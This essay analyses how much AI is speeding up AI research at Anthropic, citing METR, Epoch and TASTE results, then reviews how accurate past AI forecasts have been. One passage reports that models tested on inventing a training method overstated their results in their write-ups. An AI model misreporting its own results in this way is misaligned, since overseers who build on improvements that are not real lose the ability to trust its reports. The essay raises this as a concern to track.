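Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as they had between 2021 and 2024. In a July note on METR's site, Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, estimated how much more research that could represent.

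If coding took half of a researcher's time and every piece of code still needed the same amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold. So either the other work doesn't limit output so strictly, or much of the new code isn't equivalent to the old.

If researchers write eight times as much code, Kwa's simplest model, which gives coding and other work equal weight, yields an uplift of the square root of 8, or 2.8. The uplift stays close to 2.8 if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, coding has to become perhaps 23 times as fast for researchers to write eight times as much, which frees about a third of their week for other things. If it is a good substitute, coding has to become only about five times as fast, because researchers shift most of their time to it.

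The quality of the code makes a bigger difference. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Correcting for the extra length reduces the estimated uplift to 2.1. One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave about 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of 1.6. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5.

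These figures cover only coding and date from the spring, before Anthropic trained its newest internal models. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimates a lower speed-up for engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic, of 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times by the spring.

### What METR's range means for uplift

Forecasters who use METR's report need to know how much of the acceleration AI caused. Lifland and colleagues use a factor of 1.7, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Crediting AI with 80% of the extra speed on a linear scale would give 1.8. The choice of method therefore matters little, but METR's uncertainty about the total acceleration matters a great deal.

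The last column below uses the earlier rule of thumb that progress speeds up by researchers' uplift to the power of 0.39.

| Total acceleration | Part due to AI, if its share is 80% | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 1.4 (other companies' models included) | 1.3 | 2 |
| 2 (METR's central estimate) | 1.7 | 4 |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 2.4 | 9.5 |

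A coding uplift of 2 to 2.8, the upper part of the range from Kwa's model, would account for an acceleration of 1.3 to 1.5 times. An acceleration of 1.7 times would require AI to help with more than coding, or the newest models to be much more useful than those of the spring. Both are plausible, but the lower rows of the table depend more on evidence that the public can't see.

If AI's share of a doubling were only 50%, as it could be if the other causes from late 2025 had persisted, AI would have accelerated progress by a factor of about 1.4. The uplift needed would then be 2.4, close to Kwa's estimate.

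### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's scaling policy, which sets out when the company must strengthen its precautions, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In Cotra's summary, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI is the cause, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

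In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one of the main indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

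In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic intends as an early warning. According to KSL, METR also said publicly that the August report had understated the acceleration overall.

The plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful. But a reader of the public report could have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that Anthropic was well below 2.

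In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It said this was based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. The statement is therefore only weak confirmation of METR's estimate, because the policy allows Anthropic to count the threshold as met on the basis of a forecast. At the time of the amended filing, the company had said only that it was evaluating the implications.

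### What AI does without the researchers

METR found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers described early "signs of life" in several areas. Researchers outside Anthropic have tested how well AI does when it has to supply the ideas and judgement as well as the labour.

The most direct test is Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Two models were given thousands of dollars to spend on experiments and asked to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. That would be a serious problem for a company that let AI decide which findings to build on, because later work would rely on improvements that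 weren't real.

Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the problem. Both had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether AI can invent such a method.

In July, Kirgis and colleagues ran a broader test, covering whole research projects, and reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. In both tests, AI could run experiments but made poor use of them.

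*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests judgement separately from the rest of research. Models had to choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for people.

With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the best model may have been little better than chance. In November Sarah Wang ran the test on newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly below it, which could easily be bad luck. The newer models were much better at coding but showed no sign of improvement on this test.

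Poor judgement does more harm when a company has many proposals to choose from. Suppose it has eight and compares them in pairs over three rounds, keeping the better of each pair. A judge who is right 77% of the time will end up with the best proposal 46% of the time. A judge who is right 60% of the time will end up with it 22% of the time, and tossing a coin will select it 12.5% of the time.

The test's labels record experts' opinions, but nobody has carried out all the proposals to see which were better. Safety research may be harder to judge than research on capabilities, where a benchmark often shows whether an idea worked. The P-Zero results, in which Opus 5 matched human experts' taste, came from tasks with checkable answers, so AI may be acquiring good judgement first in areas where it can learn from results.

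### Whether the two kinds of evidence conflict

METR measured how fast thousands of people and their AI systems improved models together, while the experiments measured what AI achieved on its own. The joint work can speed up a lot even if AI still does badly without people.

For example, a researcher might have ten ideas, only one of which will work, and enough time to test one a week. Finding the good idea takes five and a half weeks on average. If AI can implement all ten in a week, the researcher finds it within a week, even if AI can't predict which one will work. Fast trial and error then replaces some of the researcher's judgement.

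Researchers can run many tests instead of choosing carefully among them only while each test needs little compute. If each one needs a large share of the company's chips for a week, faster coding saves little time and the researcher still has to choose well. So AI could greatly speed up small experiments at Anthropic and still fail to invent a major new training method.

The experiments also used weaker systems than Anthropic's staff had in October. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom thezvi quotes, says AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders do. Larger budgets might have improved the results of Epoch's test, though Kirgis and colleagues' agents spent less than half of their AI budget.

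The twelvefold uplift that staff reported is harder to reconcile with these experiments. If AI makes a researcher 12 times as productive overall, the work it doesn't speed up made up at most a twelfth of the original job. Choosing ideas, interpreting results and talking to colleagues surely took more than that. Unless quick trial and error has replaced most of this work, the staff are probably overestimating their uplift. A fourfold uplift, which METR's central estimate implies under the rule of thumb, is easier to believe because it allows such work to have been up to a quarter of the job.

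### What would make the acceleration compound or fade

METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident of this. A speedup can fade even without such a bottleneck. Cotra points out that a company whose research has sped up needs more and more help from AI just to maintain the new pace, because ideas get harder to find.

Suppose a company's workforce doubles every year and its computing power for experiments doubles twice a year. If the two matter equally, research effort doubles 1.5 times a year. Suppose also that this growth is just enough to make up for the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, so algorithms improve at a steady pace.

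If algorithms then improve twice as fast, the company also uses up the easier ideas twice as fast, so research effort now has to double three times a year. Computing power still doubles twice, so labour has to double four times for the average to be three. Hiring provides one of those doublings, and AI has to provide the other three. In this made-up example, AI's uplift must grow eightfold every year to keep the pace from falling.

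Anthropic's staff reported about twice as much uplift from the newest internal model as they had from Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. If that doubling took four months and continued at the same rate, uplift would grow eightfold in a year, just enough in the example. Faster growth would make the acceleration compound. If uplift stopped growing, even at 12, progress would gradually return to its old pace.

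Uplift is more likely to keep growing if AI takes over the parts of research that people still do. In August, Claude was doing a quarter of research work from start to finish under human supervision. That share is useful to follow, especially if the supervision decreases. Models with better judgement would also help a company waste fewer large experiments and so use its chips more efficiently. If models remain near chance on tests like *TASTE*, people will have to keep choosing the ideas, and the time this takes will limit how much AI can speed up research overall.

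The acceleration would also fade if much of it came from a burst of hiring or from one unusually large training run. Anthropic's next few internal models should help show whether it did. In the six months from October 2026, the old pace would add seven or eight points to Anthropic's AECI score, and the recent pace would add 14 or 15. A gain of 20 points would suggest the acceleration was compounding, though METR would need several models to be sure the extra points were not noise.

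Higher scores alone wouldn't show that AI had begun to supply the important ideas. A better test would be to repeat Epoch's experiment with a new method, devised by humans, that the models had never encountered.

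## How accurate past AI forecasts have been

Past AI forecasts are one guide to how far to trust people who expect AGI by 2028, or who doubt it. Forecasters have made large mistakes in both directions. Several of the field's founders expected human-level AI decades too soon, while most people who made forecasts in the past few years underestimated progress.

### Simon, Newell and Minsky

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) shows that they were extrapolating from quick early successes. Computers could already play decent checkers, compose music and design small electric motors. Simon (1998) recalled in an email that they had made these and two other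 predictions at an operations research meeting.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, so chess took 40 years instead of ten. The theorem is harder to date because people can disagree about what counts as important, but the AI proofs of 2026 would certainly qualify, and they came almost 60 years after the deadline.

Simon went further in 1965, when he wrote that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within 20 years. That includes physical work, so he was forecasting AGI under one of the most demanding definitions, and his forecast is now 41 years overdue. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected researchers to largely solve the problem of AI "within a generation". *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* lists both forecasts.

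A few famous quotations can't establish that people repeatedly overhyped AI in the past and so are probably doing it again, an argument that Muehlhauser (2016), who studied this history for Open Philanthropy, had come across. Simon's and Minsky's forecasts are good evidence that brilliant insiders can be wrong by decades, but not of what the whole field believed. Most of the people Donald Michie polled in 1972 thought human-level AI would take 50 years or more, though they are rarely quoted.

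### A database of predictions and a misread column

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to replace the famous quotations with data. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year given a 50% chance if there was one.

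The predicted dates often differed by 50 years or more. Of the 62 predictions that the paper attributes to experts, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. The paper concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when AI would arrive. It also found little support for the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

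The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake, as Armstrong and Sotala agreed. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the published data did not record who was an expert. The column that Armstrong and Sotala seem to have used recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument. Several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, therefore appeared in both groups.

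Armstrong then grouped the predictions by who made them. The share that put AI 10 to 25 years away was 54% among researchers working on AGI and 47% among futurists, but only 27% among other AI researchers. So a predictor's background matters, though the groups were small and the difference doesn't show which of them was right.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a version of the data with 65 predictions, after duplicates and survey results were removed. Only six were made before 1980. All six predicted AI in less than 30 years, the median for the whole set, and the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 64. Predictions made before and after 2000 put AI about equally far ahead. The saying that AI is always 20 years away therefore has some truth to it, but the unusually short forecasts from before 1980 came from only six people.

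Armstrong and Sotala's explanation for poor forecasts doesn't depend on the faulty column. People become good at predicting things when they soon find out whether they were right, and nobody who forecasts AGI has found out yet. They also thought people can predict steady work fairly well but can't predict insights. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis. They thought a proof probably wasn't close because the problem was so old.

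### Ninety per cent of whose code?

In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, the best-known recent example of a forecast that seemed too early. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), a critical scorecard on a self-published site, argues that the claim quietly became one about code "at Anthropic" when the deadline passed.

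Amodei hadn't said whose code he meant or how to count it. His prediction was false in September 2025 if it covered all the code that people and machines write. It was much closer if he meant only Anthropic's code, because AI probably did write most of that by autumn, although "most" could be well short of 90%. His supporters and critics can therefore give different dates for when the prediction came true while agreeing about what AI was doing.

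### Eighteen months of forecasts that were too slow

In October 2026, Todd scored the forecasts of several groups, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
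| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
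| AI solves an open problem of Millennium Prize rank | AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not large yet | Not large yet |

The mathematics forecast was the worst of these. The median researcher in ESPAI's 2024 round expected the result to take almost 30 years, but it took 21 months. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. He had thought that solving hard problems with known answers might be much easier than having a new idea. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict it. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

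Todd gives two reasons for his own misses. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster pace continued. He also thought about scores on the wrong scale. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as from 10% to 20%, although it looks much smaller on a chart.

FrontierMath shows how much the scale matters. An AI that scores 2% gets one answer right for every 49 it gets wrong, and one that scores 40% gets two right for every three wrong, a 33-fold improvement in the ratio. If 2% was the starting point for 2025, another year at the same pace would bring the score to 96% by the end of 2026, close to what happened. But OpenAI's o3 had raised the record to 24% around the start of 2025. From there, the ratio only doubled during the year, and the same method gives 58%, so a forecaster who used the right scale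 could still have predicted far too little progress.

Some forecasters did much better than those in Todd's table. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Todd made his forecast after the survey and predicted a lower score than that for the end of 2026. The survey forecasts were about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, where the forecast was 88% and the actual score was 81%.

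Older forecasts also look better than Todd's title suggests. In Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander checked the 32 milestones for which researchers had predicted dates in the 2016 ESPAI survey. He thought the forecasts were "just right" overall as of 2023, when AI could write school essays but still couldn't fold laundry.

Forecasting errors seem to have grown with the pace of progress in 2026. By early March, one forecaster thought their mid-January prediction about time horizons was clearly too cautious. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the same forecaster also reconsiders a prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. That prediction had seemed to fail within months, but the result was more ambiguous on a closer look.

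### The 2022 tournament, scored

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament is a stricter test, because everyone answered the same questions at about the same time. By the time of Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. On four questions about AI, participants had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

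| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The four outcomes weren't independent, since all of them depended on language models improving quickly. If they had been, the superforecasters' answers would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' answers about 1 in 500, which would be very strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. If the four outcomes instead amount to a single surprise, the experts gave it only about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did.

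Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than the educated members of the public who took part. But individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

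The participants expected too much of green technology, which makes it harder to explain their AI misses as a general reluctance to predict change. Superforecasters thought machines would be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and experts thought 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

### *AI 2027* after 20 months

*AI 2027* contains enough dated details for people to compare the pace of real progress with the scenario's. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, the AI Futures Project put it at 70–90%.

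| Item | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start on its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
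| China's lag behind the best American models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
| China merges its AI projects and gives them priority | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |

Revenue is the item most clearly ahead of schedule. The forecasters considered their forecast of public attention to AI their largest error, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project update, Kokotajlo's team accepted that this item perhaps shouldn't count towards the pace, since AI doesn't improve faster when more people talk about it.

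Time horizons are now well behind the scenario too. A central version of it had AI completing tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, with 80% success by the end of 2026. The Mythos preview's horizon in May was 3.1 hours, which would have had to double more than five times in seven months to reach 120 hours. At the trend since 2023, it would double fewer than two times in that period.

The estimated speed-up of AI research was one of the lowest-scoring items in February, at 17%. One of the scenario's authors explained in a comment at Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. After METR's report in November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. The item went from far behind to ahead within nine months largely because people were guessing at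 the speed-up until METR looked inside a company.

The rise from 65% to 70–90% doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up between February and August. For the August score, the team dropped its old benchmark predictions, including the bad miss on SWE-bench. The February figure of 65% also gave each category equal weight. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75%, with a median of 84%, both within August's range. These figures were higher because nearly half of the predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

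The forecast depends heavily on the exact pace. Kokotajlo calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review from that autumn, judged the forecasts more favourably than the forecasters themselves did. It found that by late September AI had come within three points of the scenario's August scores on two benchmarks, and called this about a month late. Critics replied that the scenario had only come out in April, so a month's delay was a slowdown of at least 20%, and one put it at a third. The review's SWE-bench figure also came from a model that made several attempts in parallel, and its benchmark for computer use was a revised version of the one in the scenario.

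A better objection to this kind of scoring is that few people disputed the scenario's predictions for 2025. One sceptic in the same discussion expected to disagree with it only from the start of 2027, when its AI no longer needs human researchers to keep improving. Accurate predictions for the years before then are weak evidence for the scenario's later ones.

### Which forecasts get a score

People can score an AI forecast only once something has happened, and this distorts the record in both directions. Suppose forecasters give each of 100 milestones a median date of 2030 and are perfectly calibrated, so half arrive before then and half after. Anyone who looks back in 2026 at the milestones already reached will find that they all came early. The Mathematical Olympiad question is an example. If AI had not reached gold-medal level in 2025, the question would still be open, and nobody would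 have counted it in the forecasters' favor.

The failed predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected have the opposite problem, because they include only early dates. A prediction could be proved too early by 2012 only if its date had already passed, so one that named 2060 couldn't yet be counted as a failure.

Questions about a score on a fixed date are less prone to this problem, but a review before that date can still only catch forecasts that were too low. Scores on FrontierMath passed Todd's forecast of 32% long before the deadline, so he could count it as a miss in October. He thinks his median forecast of $225 billion for the industry's revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high, but he can't confirm that until the end of December.

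How accurate forecasters appear also depends on what they are asked. They are often asked about benchmarks because the answers are easy to check, and AI companies make the fastest progress on work with checkable answers. Open Philanthropy analysed a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes and also found that members had underestimated progress on benchmarks. If organisers had asked more about household robots or unsupervised office work, the same people might have overestimated progress.

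### Who made the forecasts, and who scored them

Todd has a stake in the result, because many readers accused him of falling for company hype when his 2025 essay argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. His scorecard largely vindicates him, but he reports his misses as well as his successes, and anyone can check the benchmark and revenue figures. The ranking of groups depends most on his judgement, because the groups didn't all answer the same questions.

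The company leaders' good score is the least certain. Intelligibberish examined a handful of prominent predictions by Amodei, Altman and Musk and counted three clear failures and no clean successes. Musk postpones his AGI date whenever it passes. Todd is more generous, saying that things leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Both can be right, since bold predictions about AGI or jobs attract more attention than modest ones about the next model.

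Leaders also gain from naming early dates. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030*, the essay that Todd later rescored, compared listening to them with asking tobacco executives about the safety of tobacco. This incentive is a reason to discount leaders' forecasts, but it doesn't show by how much. Todd's rule of thumb doesn't either when the forecast is for something years away. In March 2025 Anthropic expected powerful AI by early 2027, about two years later. That date could slip to early 2028 if what leaders predict can take up to a year longer than they say, or to 2031 if it can take up to three times as long.

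Researchers without products to sell have biases too. People with surprising beliefs are more likely to announce them, and AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates that this makes the median public prediction earlier by less than a decade. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that the optimism of people who choose to enter the field has a bigger effect, and could make researchers' dates decades too early. Both estimates predate the current boom. Since 2022, researchers' median dates for many milestones have turned out to be too late, so if the bias still exists, something else has outweighed it on those milestones.

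Superforecasters have no such reason to be early, and their record in geopolitics is excellent. They usually start from how often similar things have happened, then adjust slightly for the case at hand. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, and AI solved one in September. Alexander suggests two interpretations of such misses. They may all reflect a single mistake, since AI's abilities tend to improve together, and even good forecasters are sometimes wrong. Or AI may be a field where starting from past frequencies works less well than trusting a big idea, such as that more computing power reliably produces better models.

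If superforecasters made a single mistake about AI, their later forecasts should overestimate progress about as often as they underestimate it. They have underestimated it for four years, which favours a persistent tendency over a single mistake, though four years of related questions is a short record.

Even a long record of accurate short-range forecasts might not identify the best long-range forecaster. In the 2022 tournament, the people who did best on the questions resolved so far had similar views on risks up to 2100 to those who did worst. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked for evidence in older forecasts of ten years or more and found little, partly because they were too vague to score. The tournament should provide some evidence in 2030, when the institute scores a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists.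 Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

AI forecasting systems now match top human forecasters on short-range questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* replies that people still led on some of those questions. Nobody has tested these systems on questions that look as far ahead as most AGI forecasts.

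### Correcting an AGI date for past errors

A tempting response to Todd's results is to move every AGI date earlier by the amount that forecasters have been wrong. The LEAP experts' median of 2050, which assumes that AGI arrives this century, was 24 years away when they gave it. The correction depends on which past error one applies:

| Past forecast | Time it took, as a share of the time expected | LEAP's 2050 becomes |
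|---|---|---|
| Researchers on a problem of Millennium Prize rank | About 6% | Autumn 2027 |
| Todd on FrontierMath | About 25% | 2032 |
| Most forecasters on GDP and employment | No clear error | 2050 |

These corrections cover almost the whole range of opinion about AGI, so the method can't settle the argument by itself. The correction from mathematics is almost certainly too large. A computer can check a proof, but LEAP's definition requires AI to be good at every non-physical occupation, including those in which nobody can check the work for months. AI will meet that definition only when the abilities that improve most slowly are good enough.

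Making no correction is probably wrong too. Forecasters were right about GDP and jobs because they expected little to change, which is usually a safe prediction over 18 months. Those figures also depend on how fast employers adopt AI, whereas AGI as LEAP defines it only has to be on sale. The forecasts about revenue and the share of tasks done with AI's help come closest to measuring useful work. People underestimated both, but by much less than they underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Correcting for an error of that size would bring a forecast date of 2050 forward by years, but not to 2028.
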